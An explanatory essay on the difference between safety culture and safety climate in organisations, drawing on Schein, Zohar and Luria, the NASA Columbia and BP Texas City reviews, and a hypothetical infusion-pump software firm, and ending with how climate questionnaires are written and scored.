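# Safety culture and safety climate: how they differ and why it matters for managing risk in technology organisations

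## What safety culture and safety climate mean

Safety culture and safety climate are concepts from organisational psychology and safety research. Safety culture is the set of shared, largely unstated assumptions that govern how an organisation treats danger, and it changes slowly. Safety climate, which can change quickly, is the shared perception among an organisation's members, at a given time, of how much priority safety receives. Researchers and managers use both terms, often interchangeably, in nuclear power, oil refining, aviation, railways and hospitals.

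Confusing safety culture with safety climate causes trouble when people try to measure or improve safety. Better answers on a staff survey are evidence about climate, but they don't show how managers will decide the next time a safety concern threatens a deadline. That decision may depend on assumptions nobody thought to ask about.

BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) describes culture as "unstated assumptions that govern how we do things within an organization". By climate it means whatever most affects how people handle one area of their work, for instance safety, during a given period. It adds that culture lies deeper and takes longer to change, while climate "more immediately reflects the attention of leadership". NASA had hired BST, a consultancy, after the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven were lost in February 2003. The accident's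 investigators had concluded that NASA's history and culture contributed as much to the loss as any technical failure.

Culture is also broader than climate. It affects everything an organisation does, from hiring to budgets, whereas a climate is always *for* something. Payne, Bergman and colleagues point out in *Safety Climate of Small-to-Medium Enterprises* that one organisation has many climates at once, for instance for safety, customer service and diversity. In EHS Today's *Understanding Safety's Role in Culture and Climate*, BST's president, R. Scott Stricoff, called it a mistake to think of a separate "safety culture" at all. On this view, an organisation has one culture, which supports safety more or less well. The objection is fair, but the usual term does no harm if read as shorthand for the parts of the general culture that affect safety.

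### Schein's three levels

Schein (1983), a management scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined culture in *Organizational Culture* as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group has developed while learning to survive in its surroundings and to hold together. Members think these assumptions are valid because they have worked well enough, and teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. A group therefore needs some shared history before it has a culture. A three-month-old start-up may have hardly any safety culture, even if its founders want one and have put up safety posters.

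*Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein, 2010) divides organisational culture into three levels, according to how visible each is to an observer. An invented firm that designs road bridges can illustrate all three.

Artefacts are whatever a visitor can see, hear or feel. At the bridge firm, each calculation sheet has signature boxes for the engineer who did the calculation and for a checker, and both are always signed. Schein warned that artefacts are easy to observe but hard to decipher. He gave the example of pyramids, which were tombs for the Egyptians but both temples and tombs for the Mayans. Similarly, the checker's signature might mean that another engineer redid the whole calculation, or that somebody collected signatures without anyone checking the work.

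Espoused values are what an organisation says it values, for example in mission statements and published policies. The bridge firm promises in its handbook that a second engineer independently checks every calculation, and the partners sincerely repeat this promise to clients.

Basic assumptions are beliefs so taken for granted that members seldom state or question them. Suppose the engineers at this firm assume that a senior colleague's calculations are right. A junior checker then looks over the sheet for missing units and signs it, and a junior who spent two days redoing a partner's work would seem rude or odd. At a rival firm with the same form and the same promise in its handbook, the engineers may assume that everybody makes mistakes, so a checker who never found one would attract notice. A visitor could not learn about this difference from the firms' forms and handbooks.

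In Schein's account, an assumption starts as somebody's proposal. Perhaps a founder of the first firm, late with a design, once suggested that an experienced engineer's sheets needed only a skim. At that stage, anyone could argue with the idea. But the bridge stood, and so did the next one. With repeated success, the proposal became a shared belief and then an assumption, and people forgot that it had ever been open to debate.

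Where danger is rare, this way of learning can mislead people, because skipping a precaution nearly always works. Suppose that one design in 200 contains a dangerous error that only a proper check would catch. About 78 per cent of firms that skip the check would get through their next 50 designs without such an error (0.995^50 ≈ 0.78). Those firms would wrongly conclude from experience that skipping the check is safe.

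Assumptions are hard to change. Schein argued that questioning one releases anxiety, which people escape by distorting or denying what they see. In the 1983 paper, he wrote that an assumption can be recognised when members refuse to discuss the matter, or think the person who raised it ignorant or insane. Bringing it to the surface takes an insider who holds the assumption and an outsider who asks the right questions. The nuclear industry's later use of the term "culture" has moved closer to Schein's. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, Caroline Pike, an adviser at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), attributes culture's power to its often unconscious effect on behaviour.

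### Espoused values and enacted priorities

An organisation can hold a value sincerely and still act against it. Schein gives the example of American companies that praise teamwork but reward individual competitiveness. Hewlett-Packard espoused consensus and teamwork under the name "The HP Way", yet engineers in its computer division discovered they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. BST found a similar gap at NASA, which listed safety among its four core values. Staff were strongly committed to safety in concept but did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management.

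Enacted priorities, by contrast, are what an organisation actually rewards, funds and decides when safety competes with speed or cost. An organisation reveals these priorities only when it has to give something up. A company with enough time and money for both a thorough test and an on-time launch doesn't show which it would sacrifice.

Managers who announce a new "culture" have usually announced a set of espoused values. Schein (1990), in *Organisational culture*, complained about the habit of applying the label to values that senior management wants to instil. Enacted priorities, which a researcher can observe in budgets, promotions and launch decisions, are better evidence of culture. They are still artefacts in Schein's scheme and can be misread, but a long run of them is difficult to explain without some idea of what the decision-makers take for granted. Employees watch the same decisions,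 and climate forms from the conclusions they draw.

### Climate as a shared perception

The standard definition of safety climate comes from the organisational psychologist Dov Zohar. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, quote it as "shared perceptions with regard to safety policies, procedures and practices". Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, define these three terms. Policies set an organisation's goals and the means of reaching them. Procedures guide action towards those goals. Practices are how supervisors in each unit interpret and apply the policies and procedures day to day. At the bridge firm, the policy is independent checking, and the procedure is the two-signature form with its instructions. The practice is what a team leader tells the checker on the evening before a deadline.

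Zohar and Luria insisted that the perceptions that matter are those of enacted policies and procedures, not formally declared ones. Employees face many rules, many of them inconsistent, and can't tell from any single rule which goal has priority. So they look for a pattern in how managers handle conflicts between goals. If managers repeatedly ignore safety issues, or attend to them only when production allows, workers infer that safety has low priority and that speed is more likely to be rewarded, and they act accordingly.

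Perceptions of the workplace, such as "my manager stops the job when a guard is missing", differ from attitudes, which are personal outlooks such as "accidents are a matter of fate". Griffin and Curcuruto note that many questionnaires have mixed the two, which made the link between climate scores and accidents harder to see.

The perceptions must also be shared, so researchers report two properties of a climate. Its level is how favourable the answers are on average. Its strength is how closely members of the group agree, which researchers commonly measure by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. For example, two teams of ten people might rate the priority of safety from 1 to 5. If everyone in the first team answers 3, and the second team splits evenly between 1 and 5, both teams average 3, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and 2 in the second. The first team has a strong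 climate of middling level. The second hardly has a common climate at all, and nobody in it gave the average answer. In earlier work on army units, Zohar and Luria found that the level depended on how often supervisors favoured safety when it conflicted with the mission, and the strength on how consistently they did so.

Safety climate varies within an organisation because practice varies by supervisor. Zohar and Luria describe a supervisor who tells workers to disregard certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind schedule. Those workers can correctly believe that the company's rules are good but that safety in their own group is poor. A company-wide average may hide such a group.

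### Where the terms came from

Safety climate is the older term. Zohar introduced it in 1980 in a study of Israeli factories. In *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, Judge, Mosher and Simpson quote the original definition as "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environment". "Molar" perceptions are general impressions of the whole environment rather than views of particular rules.

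The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the IAEA, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident and expanded on it in a 1988 report on the principles of nuclear safety. Neither report settled the term's meaning, but the group formally defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants.

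The nuclear group's definition differs in kind from Schein's because it describes a desirable condition, which a plant may have or lack. For Schein, any group with enough shared history has a culture, good or bad, so the bridge firm whose juniors never question a partner has one, as does its rival. People who say that an organisation "has no safety culture" are using the nuclear group's definition. In Schein's terms, they mean that its assumptions are dangerous.

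The nuclear experts recognised that underlying attitudes are hard to assess. They called these attitudes intangible and proposed to judge them by tangible signs. They also expected every reader to reply that they already did all this, so they added a long list of questions for self-examination.

Research on safety culture and research on safety climate have developed in parallel, without agreement on how the two concepts relate. *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* (Li, Goerlandt and colleagues, 2022) found 649 journal papers with "safety culture" in the title and 492 with "safety climate", up to the end of 2018. These titles don't reliably show which concept a paper studied, so a reader has to look at what the researchers did. In their chapter on smaller firms, Payne and colleagues observe that most studies of "safety culture" used questionnaires,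 so the research reveals much more about climate than about culture. Conversely, *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010), a study of chemical plants, explains that it uses "climate" for what the wider safety literature usually calls culture.

| | Safety culture | Safety climate |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Shared assumptions about danger and how to treat it | Shared perceptions of the priority safety receives |
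| Depth | Mostly below awareness; members seldom state it | Near the surface; members can report it when asked |
| Speed of change | Slow, typically years | Faster, sometimes within weeks of an accident or a change in leaders' attention |
| Usual method of study | Observation and interviews, ideally over a long period | Questionnaires that measure the level and strength of agreement |
| Who can alter it, and how fast | Leaders, over years, if they act consistently and the group sees the new way work | Senior managers and supervisors, within weeks or months, though the change may not last |

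### An announcement, a survey and a late release

A hypothetical company of 300 people writes the software for infusion pumps, the machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. In March the chief executive tells all staff that safety comes first and that anyone may object to a release. In the company's monthly staff survey, agreement with the statement "managers here put safety before deadlines" rises from 3.1 to 3.9 on a five-point scale by April.

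In May, a release is three weeks late. An engineer objects that nobody has tested what the pump does if the power fails during a dose. The head of product asks whether she can show that the pump would malfunction, and she can't without the test. The head of product approves the release and puts the test on the list for June, and the pumps work.

The company did adopt a new espoused value in March, and its climate improved: staff believed, with some reason, that safety now counted for more. That belief may also have improved upward communication, the passing of concerns and bad news from staff to managers, since the engineer might have kept quiet in February.

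The enacted priority did not change, and the schedule still took precedence when it conflicted with safety. The underlying assumption seems to be that a release is safe until somebody proves otherwise, and the chief executive's speech did not change it. BST noticed the same reversed burden of proof when it reviewed the Columbia investigation. Managers there had required people to prove that a problem existed instead of making sure that there was none. Because the pumps worked, everyone who took part in the decision has one more reason to think it was sound.

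A single decision is weak evidence, because the head of product may have weighed the risk carefully and made a defensible exception. Distinguishing an exception from an assumption would require knowing whether anybody in the room found the demand for proof strange, whether the June test took place, and what happened at the next late release.

The decision will probably affect the survey results eventually. The engineer's colleagues heard about it within the hour and will rate managers lower, but people in other departments may never hear of it. The average might slip to 3.6 while the answers vary more, so climate strength would fall along with the average. After a few more releases like this one, the average could be back near 3.1.

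Stricoff explained this kind of relapse by comparing culture to a heavy magnet and climate to a light piece of metal that the magnet pulls back into line. The article describes a hypothetical site where a worker dies because colleagues locked out the wrong machine. Locking out a machine means cutting off its power and securing it so that it can't start while someone works on it. The site's rules required a supervisor to verify each lockout, but its experienced workers had got used to going ahead when no supervisor was free. After the death, the site retrains everyone, puts up signs and adds a check by a second worker. Stricoff predicted that the shortcut would return, because the staff still assume that the best site is the most productive one and that experienced workers need no checking, and each check that finds nothing wrong seems to confirm those assumptions. The case is an illustration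 by a consultant whose firm sells culture change, and it isn't evidence of how often climates relapse, but it does offer a mechanism that matches Schein's account of how success creates assumptions.

### Occupational safety and system safety

"Safety" covers two things. Occupational safety means protecting workers from everyday injuries such as falls and cuts. System safety means preventing rare, large failures of a technology or process; the chemical industry calls it process safety, and NASA calls it mission safety. A fall from a ladder usually hurts one person, while a refinery explosion can kill many, including people who live nearby.

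An organisation can be good at personal safety and bad at process safety, as BP's American refineries showed. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel under the former US Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had stressed personal safety in recent years and significantly improved it, but had not stressed process safety. Before the explosion BP measured process safety mainly by injury rates, and the panel concluded that the fall in those rates gave the company a false sense of confidence that its refineries were controlling the larger hazards acceptably.

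Perceptions can split in the same way, and BST offered a reason. Problems of industrial safety, its term for everyday safety, tend to be straightforward, and fixing them seldom threatens a programme's schedule or budget. Repairing a handrail is cheap, but resolving a doubt about a spacecraft's design may delay the programme by months. Employees can therefore watch managers fix every loose handrail and correctly conclude that industrial safety has high priority, even if those managers have not yet faced a decision about the technology that could threaten the schedule or budget, or have faced one and chosen badly.

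People also learn about lapses in personal safety sooner than lapses in system safety, because minor injuries are common enough for them to notice when precautions slip. A major accident may not happen for decades, and the Baker panel warned that time without one does not prove that all is well and can breed complacency. Staff may therefore rate system safety highly only because they have never seen it fail.

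A questionnaire therefore has to specify which kind of safety it is about. At the pump company, an office worker who agrees that "safety comes first here" may be thinking of everyday hazards such as trailing cables and bad chairs. BST printed a definition of mission safety in its NASA survey. In their study of chemical plants, Payne and colleagues defined process safety climate separately, as employees' perceptions of process safety policies, procedures and practices. They asked whether systems were in place to prevent large backlogs, out-of-date drawings and the improper bypassing of safeguards.

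## How theorists relate culture to climate, and how leaders shape both

Even when a questionnaire specifies the kind of safety it covers, theorists disagree about how its results relate to culture. Some think a survey captures the surface of a culture, and others think it measures one part of it. Still others suspect that different disciplines gave the names "culture" and "climate" to much the same thing. The disagreement matters to managers because it bears on whether a better climate is an improvement in the culture, a sign of one, or neither.

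### Four accounts of the relationship

*Climate as a snapshot.* The US National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* follows the researchers Mearns and Flin, who in 1999 described safety climate as a snapshot of the workforce's current perceptions. On this view, climate is shallower and more changeable than culture. Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on safety culture*, add that a survey covers only selected aspects of a culture, in moderate depth, and can be hard to interpret without other evidence.

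Schein (1999), in *Sense and Nonsense about Culture and Climate*, gives a further reason to keep the concepts apart. A visitor notices at once that two organisations feel different, but can't tell why from the feeling alone. Schein therefore treats climate as an artefact produced by espoused values and basic assumptions. On this view, a company that improves its climate may not have changed the values and assumptions that produce it.

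Cooper (2000) takes a more practical approach in *Towards a model of safety culture*, treating climate as one component of culture. *Surfacing your safety culture* lists the model's three parts as the safety management system, people's perceptions of safety, and their behaviour. An organisation can measure the system by audit, the perceptions by a climate survey and the behaviour by observation. Each part affects the other two, so improving one should improve the others.

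If Cooper is right, a better climate is already a partial improvement in culture, and audit results and observed behaviour should then improve too. The model's main attraction is that this prediction can be tested. Its weakness is that it has no obvious place for assumptions. The infusion-pump company described earlier could have a sound release procedure, favourable survey answers and engineers who follow every written step, and still assume that a release is safe until somebody proves otherwise.

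Cooper's later *safety culture review* concludes that the evidence does not support the three-layer model of artefacts, espoused values and assumptions. The review compared that model with two others, one of them Cooper's own, so readers may want an independent assessment. Theorists' positions on how culture relates to climate are also less distinct than they sound. In *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, Cooper (2004) counts Glendon and Stanton among those who treat climate as a component of culture, although they also call climate surveys a snapshot.

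Denison (1996), in *What is the difference between organizational culture and organizational climate?*, noticed that culture researchers had begun to use surveys and compare organisations on standard dimensions. This seemed to contradict the founding ideas of their field, and it closely resembled earlier climate research. Denison concluded that the two terms refer less to distinct phenomena than to different interpretations of the same ones. Climate researchers study the situation people are in and how it affects them, usually to improve it, while culture researchers try to understand how the situation came about.

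Climate and culture researchers would ask different questions about the same event, such as an engineer keeping quiet in a release meeting. A climate researcher would ask how many of the engineer's colleagues think objections are welcome, and whether teams with more favourable answers report more faults. A culture researcher would ask when silence became normal in these meetings and what the people present take it to mean.

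*Safety culture as part of organisational culture.* Like Stricoff, Guldenmund (2010) doubts that safety culture is a separate thing. The thesis *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* includes a review, first published in 2000, that defines it as those aspects of an organisation's culture that affect attitudes and behaviour related to risk. This is because the relevant assumptions need not mention safety. If people think that written rules are futile, they will think so of safety rules too, and a campaign about safety rules alone would miss the source of the problem.

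A case from Schein's consulting work fits this argument. At a century-old chemical firm, which Schein calls the Multi Company, memos that an outside consultant left in one department to be passed on to others almost never arrived. Schein eventually traced this to an assumption that a job is a person's private turf, which meant employees saw unsolicited information as an intrusion and a threat to their self-esteem. Although nobody at the firm would have called this a belief about safety, it would presumably have blocked a warning about a faulty valve just as it blocked the memos.

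Guldenmund's review placed climate at the level of espoused values and equated it with attitudes to safety. This fits poorly with Zohar's definition, because a worker who reports that the team leader skips checks when the job is late is describing a priority that is enacted but not espoused. Guldenmund reconsidered in an afterword written for the thesis, largely agreeing with Denison's paper, which Guldenmund had not come across when writing the review. Guldenmund suggested there that culture and climate research converge when researchers use questionnaire answers as a starting point for working out underlying assumptions, but diverge when researchers want only the scores and a ranking of departments.

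In the thesis, Guldenmund calls the combination of safety and culture an unhappy marriage, because anthropologists try to describe cultures without judging them, whereas nobody is neutral about safety. Guldenmund concludes that safety culture is "very much what a particular researcher wants to make of it".

### Culture as something an organisation has, or is

These accounts reflect a disagreement about whether managers can adjust a culture at all. Functionalists see culture as something an organisation *has*, like a budget or a maintenance system, which managers can shape to serve the organisation's goals. Interpretive theorists hold that culture is something an organisation *is*, produced by all its members as they make sense of their work together and not owned by any group, including senior management.

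Suppose the pump company's chief executive wants engineers to be able to stop a release. A functionalist would describe the desired culture, measure how far the company falls short, introduce training, targets and a formal right to object, and then measure again. Glendon and Stanton describe this kind of work at an industrial organisation, which they surveyed in 1994 and 1997 with a 58-item questionnaire. Scores improved significantly on seven of the eight factors, including one that covered trust and confidence in the organisation, although work pressure was still a problem. The survey could not show whether anybody had changed their mind about what to do when a job runs late.

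An interpretive adviser would first ask what an objection means to staff. Engineers may think that raising one implies doubt about a colleague's competence. If so, they may not use a formal right to object, because objecting would still seem insulting. The adviser would expect each department to understand the new right in its own way, and would distrust a plan that assumed they all understood it as the chief executive did.

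Glendon and Stanton deduce from the premises of the interpretive view that managers who try to manipulate a culture, especially quickly, are likely to fail. They also observe that most organisations show elements of both views. A company may run formal risk management from the top while its staff learn from past mistakes through open discussion.

Guldenmund and Schein offer workable positions in between. Guldenmund suggests changing some of the circumstances of work and showing repeatedly that the change benefits safety. People whose beliefs clash with what they now do every day will probably adjust their beliefs. Schein goes further and advises managers not to set out to change culture at all. He advises them to try to improve how well the organisation works, find out which assumptions help or hinder that, and use the helpful ones, because changing an assumption is slow and makes people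 anxious.

Schein gives the example of the Singapore Economic Development Board, which wanted teamwork but rewarded individuals. The board left individual ambition in place but defined a manager's potential partly as the ability to create a team, so ambitious people had a reason to become good at attracting others to work with them. A pump company whose engineers compete to be the cleverest could similarly give its highest status to whoever finds the worst fault before release.

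### Whether the distinction is only verbal

A sceptic could say that culture and climate differ only in name, and some evidence supports this. Ensaldo-Carrasco, Rodríguez-Chávez and colleagues (2026) report in *From concept to practice* that a search for research on safety climate in dentistry from 2002 to 2022 found only nine studies. These consistently used questionnaires, the usual instrument for climate, yet "safety culture" was the more popular term. Guldenmund recounts that in 1985 the organisational researcher William Glick suspected that the differences between culture and climate might be "more apparent than real".

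Researchers use the terms "safety culture" and "safety climate" loosely, which shows that they confuse the two ideas but not that the two are the same thing. Li and colleagues found that research under the two headings shares many topics but draws on partly different earlier work. This doesn't prove that culture and climate are distinct, since two disciplines can study the same thing. A better test is whether distinguishing them leads us to expect different events. If the distinction is real, culture and climate should differ in at least three ways.

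After a fatal accident or the arrival of a new director, perceptions should change well before assumptions do. Guldenmund cites Belgian research that found organisational culture to be stable for at least five years. The difference in speed is not clear-cut, though, because Guldenmund also warns that attitudes to safety may take a few years to change, even if the assumptions beneath them stay the same.

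A safety climate concerns only safety, so a company could improve it without changing how it handles budgets or customer complaints. A cultural assumption should affect several areas of the company's work. If managers at the pump company demand proof of harm before they delay a release, act on a bullying complaint or respond to a doubt about the accounts, the pattern suggests something more general than a low opinion of safety.

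**Persistence after leaders leave.** If favourable perceptions depend on a particular manager, they should fade when that manager leaves. An assumption should last longer, and the manager's successor should come to share it. In leadership training in the 1940s and 1950s, foremen whose attitudes changed significantly during a course reverted to their former attitudes once they returned to work. Something in the workplace evidently outweighed the effect of the course. But as Schein acknowledges, psychologists at the time thought "group norms" explained this well enough without a concept of culture.

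Schein's layered model allows artefacts and values either to match the underlying assumptions or to differ from them, as Guldenmund admits. A researcher who finds safe behaviour can therefore credit a safe culture or, if the culture is supposedly dangerous, call the behaviour superficial. Sceptics can also fairly object that neither result tests the model, since it fits both.

Researchers can address this problem by making predictions in advance. Guldenmund's research procedure requires the investigator to work out an organisation's assumptions, name situations in which they must be evident, and then check. For the pump company, a researcher might predict that the next engineer who objects to a late release will have to prove harm, even under a new head of product and with better survey scores. If the new head delays the release without such proof and nobody finds this odd, the researcher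 was wrong about the assumption. Few people have done such work, and in the afterword Guldenmund described genuine case studies of safety culture as still quite absent from the literature. The distinction between culture and climate makes sense and has practical consequences, but its support comes more from argument and scattered cases than from systematic tests.

### How leaders shape climate

Leaders shape climate mainly through decisions that employees can see. As Zohar and Luria argued, staff infer priorities from what managers do when safety and the schedule conflict. *Organizational Climate and Culture* adds that these impressions become shared through everyday interactions between colleagues.

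A calculation with invented numbers shows why conflicts matter so much. Suppose an engineer thinks the head of product is equally likely to put safety first or the schedule first. The head of product then gives a speech about safety. Of safety-first managers, 90 per cent would give such a speech, but so would 60 per cent of schedule-first managers, since they give up little by doing so. By Bayes' rule, the speech should raise the engineer's estimate that this manager puts safety first from 50 to only 60 per cent.

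Next, the head of product approves a late release over a serious objection. Suppose that a safety-first manager would do this one time in five, for some good reason, and a schedule-first manager four times in five. The engineer's estimate that the head of product is safety-first should fall from 60 to 27 per cent. After a second such approval it should be about 9 per cent. The head of product would then have to delay releases twice because of objections to bring the estimate back to 60 per cent.

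Real employees don't calculate like this, and they may give extra weight to a decision that affected a friend. Still, the example explains why a manager's speech can briefly improve the safety climate and why costly decisions can undo that improvement.

Leaders can make their decisions easier to understand by explaining them. Suppose a manager approves a late release after checking that the missing test concerns a feature nobody has switched on. Unless the manager explains this, staff will see only that another objection was overruled, and they won't be able to tell a considered exception from a habit. If the explanations start to sound alike, they may no longer help staff make that distinction.

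Schein argues that managers can change a climate only as far as the new climate is compatible with the organisation's underlying assumptions. They can't create openness in a company with a history of punishing people who bring bad news, because employees remember the punishments. Taken literally, this would rule out the quick improvements that follow a speech or an accident, so it is more plausible as a claim about improvements that last.

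### How leaders embed assumptions

Leaders shape a culture through the same kinds of action, repeated for longer, but they also need results. A founder starts with beliefs about how the organisation should work, and the group finds out which of them succeed. Schein lists five "primary embedding mechanisms" by which leaders pass on their assumptions. The examples here are from the invented pump company.

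- *What leaders pay attention to, measure and control.* The head of product opens every weekly meeting with the number of days each release is behind schedule. Nobody asks how many tests are overdue. After a year, staff can quote the first number from memory and would have to look up the second.
- *How they react to critical incidents and crises.* When a hospital reports a pump that stopped in mid-dose, the chief executive may first ask which patients are at risk, or which engineer signed the release.
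- *Deliberate role modelling and coaching.* A senior engineer takes a newcomer through a mistake in her own old design and shows how a colleague caught it.
- *How they allocate rewards and status.* The bonus may go to the team that released on time or to the tester whose objection made it late.
- *Whom they recruit, promote, retire and expel.* This mechanism can outlast the leader who uses it, because the people promoted will go on to run the meetings, handle the crises and choose the next recruits.

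Crises deserve special attention because everyone is watching and feelings run high. Schein gives an example from training groups, in which psychologists watch a set of strangers become a group. A member attacks the leader. The leader hits back, the others stay silent or approve, and the attacker apologises. Within moments the group begins to form a norm that nobody attacks the leader. If the pattern recurs, the norm may become a belief and eventually an assumption that authority is sacred. A leader who consistently thanked critics would start a different norm.

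Schein's secondary mechanisms, which express and reinforce a culture, are the organisation's structure, its systems and procedures, its buildings, the stories people tell, and formal statements such as charters. The pump company's announcement that safety comes first is one, and so is a rule that anyone may object to a release. Managers often begin with these because they can finish them in a month. If the weekly meeting and the bonuses contradict these, staff will probably believe the meeting and the bonuses.

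Schein based the division into primary and secondary on his observation of groups and his consulting work with companies, not on a controlled comparison. He conceded that there were few good models of how groups learn, and that people only partly understood how learning becomes shared. Leaders also lose influence as an organisation ages, because other groups within it accumulate experience of their own. A founder's successor may find that these groups have already learned something different.

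### When a climate hardens into an assumption

A climate that lasts long enough may become part of the culture. Suppose a new head of product at the pump company stops a release whenever a test is missing. At first, engineers think only that this manager cares about tests. They start preparing the tests earlier because an unfinished one will delay the release. Some tests reveal faults, and the team credits the new routine. Newcomers learn the routine as the way to make pumps, without hearing that the team once worked differently. By the time the head of product leaves the job, people would find it bizarre to release a pump without the power-failure test and would struggle to explain why.

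A group may not get this far. The engineers may keep seeing the tests as the manager's personal preference and drop them when a new manager doesn't ask for them. If turnover is high, the people who remember why the routine mattered may leave before they have taught it to anyone.

Safety is at a disadvantage because the time saved by a shortcut is obvious, while an accident prevented by a precaution usually goes unnoticed. The National Academies' report adds that people treat production as an urgent problem and safety as a chronic one, which makes it easy to divert attention and money from safety. Bad habits may therefore take hold more easily than good ones. Leaders can offset this a little by making successes visible, for instance by showing the whole company what a pump would have done if a tester had not caught a fault.

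People may also explain away a new practice. Schein describes an aerospace company that prided itself on trusting its employees, with flexible hours and no time clocks. After other firms in the industry had overcharged the government, new legislation forced this one to install clocks and other controls, which undermined a climate of trust that had taken 30 years to build. Schein leaves open whether the assumption that people can be trusted would gradually change, or whether employees would decide that the clocks were the government's doing and not a sign of what the company was like. Staff who dislike a new safety rule might similarly decide that it exists only to satisfy the regulator.

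When an old assumption has become dangerous, leaders sometimes replace people in key positions with people who don't hold it. In extreme cases, such as companies close to bankruptcy, they replace large numbers of staff. Schein thinks this happens because people who grew up in an organisation find it hard to change their basic assumptions. This drastic step can also remove the people who know where the hazards are.

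### Subcultures within one organisation

So far, a company's "culture" has meant something all its members share, which is rarely quite true. As an organisation grows, it divides the work, and each part learns from its own problems. At the pump company, the testers have spent years finding faults that designers had missed, while the sales staff have been losing contracts to competitors with earlier release dates. The two groups have therefore learned different lessons about the effects of delaying a release.

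Guldenmund summarises three ways of studying organisational culture, which the organisational scholar Joanne Martin distinguished. A researcher can look for one culture across the whole organisation, for several subcultures within it, or for members' constant efforts to make sense of events, which may never settle into anything permanent. Schein combines the first two, arguing that an organisation can have an overall culture as well as conflicting subcultures.

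Subcultures can follow rank, profession or employer. According to the National Academies' report, research consistently finds that senior executives rate their organisation's safety culture more highly than middle managers and front-line workers do. Among British offshore workers, Mearns and colleagues found that views of safety varied with age, occupation, seniority, shift and experience of accidents. The culture of an oil rig, according to the National Academies' report, may depend more on the contractors working on it than on the multinational that commissioned the drilling. An oil company's chief executive could use all of Schein's mechanisms at headquarters and hardly affect the people on the rig, whom other firms hire, promote and pay.

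Differences in survey answers are not enough to show that subcultures exist. If two shifts give different answers only because one has a careless supervisor this year, they differ in climate.

The boundaries may also fall in unexpected places. Guldenmund describes a study in which Jones and James examined the level at which it made sense to average the perceptions of individual sailors on US Navy ships. Averaging made sense for divisions such as navigation or maintenance, but not for whole departments or ships. A fleet commander who compared ships by their average scores would have been comparing ships whose crews had no common view.

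Subcultures both hinder and help a leader who wants change. Groups will understand the same announcement differently, and the sales staff may hear "safety first" as a criticism of sales. But some people in the company may already hold the assumption its leaders want to spread. Schein notes that an organisation with strong subcultures can draw new leaders from the subculture that best represents the direction it needs to take. The pump company could promote a tester to head of product. Whether that worked would depend partly on the sales staff, who would watch the first late release closely.

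## Questionnaire studies of safety climate

Researchers usually use questionnaires to find out how groups such as testers and sales staff see safety. Hundreds of people can fill one in over a lunch break, and researchers can then compare the scores with injury records. So most of the evidence on whether safety climate is related to accidents comes from surveys.

### Writing the questions

Zohar and Luria gave factory workers 16 statements about top management and 16 about their direct supervisor. The workers rated each from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Four examples:

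- Top management "considers safety when setting production speed and schedules".
- Top management "gives safety personnel the power they need to do their job".
- My direct supervisor "refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule".
- My direct supervisor "is strict about working safely when we are tired or stressed".

The statements in safety climate questionnaires mostly concern moments when safety competes with speed or comfort. A general statement such as "safety is important here" would hardly distinguish a good workplace from a bad one, because almost everyone would agree with it.

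Scoring is simple. Each worker's score is the average of the 16 answers. The average across a team gives the level of climate under that supervisor, and the average across the factory gives the level for top management. Zohar and Luria had started with 27 statements in each set. They lost little by cutting them, since the short and long versions correlated at 0.94 or higher. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together; 0 means no linear relation.)

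Researchers disagree about how many things a safety climate questionnaire measures. Zohar and Luria's statements covered monitoring, teaching and informing, but workers who rated managers well on one theme nearly always did so on the others, so they treated all the themes as signs of management's commitment to safety. Other researchers treat the themes separately, and Griffin and Curcuruto note that reviewers have counted more than fifty variables in climate questionnaires. Cooper proposed counting a theme as key only if it predicts actual safety performance.

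Even careful researchers can misjudge how people will read their questions. In *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)*, Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues (2011) describe how they built a questionnaire for all five Nordic countries. They chose dimensions such as management's priority for safety, fair treatment after accidents, and workers' own acceptance of risk. They then asked six people with no knowledge of safety research to sort 41 draft statements by dimension. On average, only 52 per cent of the choices matched the researchers' intentions. The team reworded, moved or dropped some of the worst statements, translated the remaining statements into the Nordic languages, and had other people translate them back into English as a check.

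Kines and colleagues began statements about the workgroup with "We who work here" rather than "I" so that each person would report on the group, not on a private attitude. They included reversed statements, where agreement indicates a poor climate. Someone who ticks "agree" down a whole page without reading it will score 4 on the ordinary statements but 2 on the reversed ones. Of the 753 construction workers who tried the first version, 93 had a gap of at least two points on some page, and the researchers excluded them. Zohar and Luria left this check out of their supervisor scale because workers were reluctant to answer negatively worded statements.

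### When a team's answers may be averaged

A team's average describes a shared climate only if the members see roughly the same thing. Researchers often test this with an index of within-group agreement:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the team's answers, and σ² is the variance expected if people answered at random. If all answers on a five-point scale are equally likely, the mean is 3. The squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2, so σ² = 2. An r_wg of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random answers would give.

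Suppose five members of one team rate the priority of safety as 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3. Their mean is 4 and their variance is 0.5, so r_wg = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Another team answers 1, 5, 5, 5 and 4. Its mean is also 4, but its variance is 3, so r_wg = 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, which researchers conventionally set to 0. Only the first team has a shared climate. The person who answered 1 in the second team may be resentful, or may be the only member who does the dangerous job.

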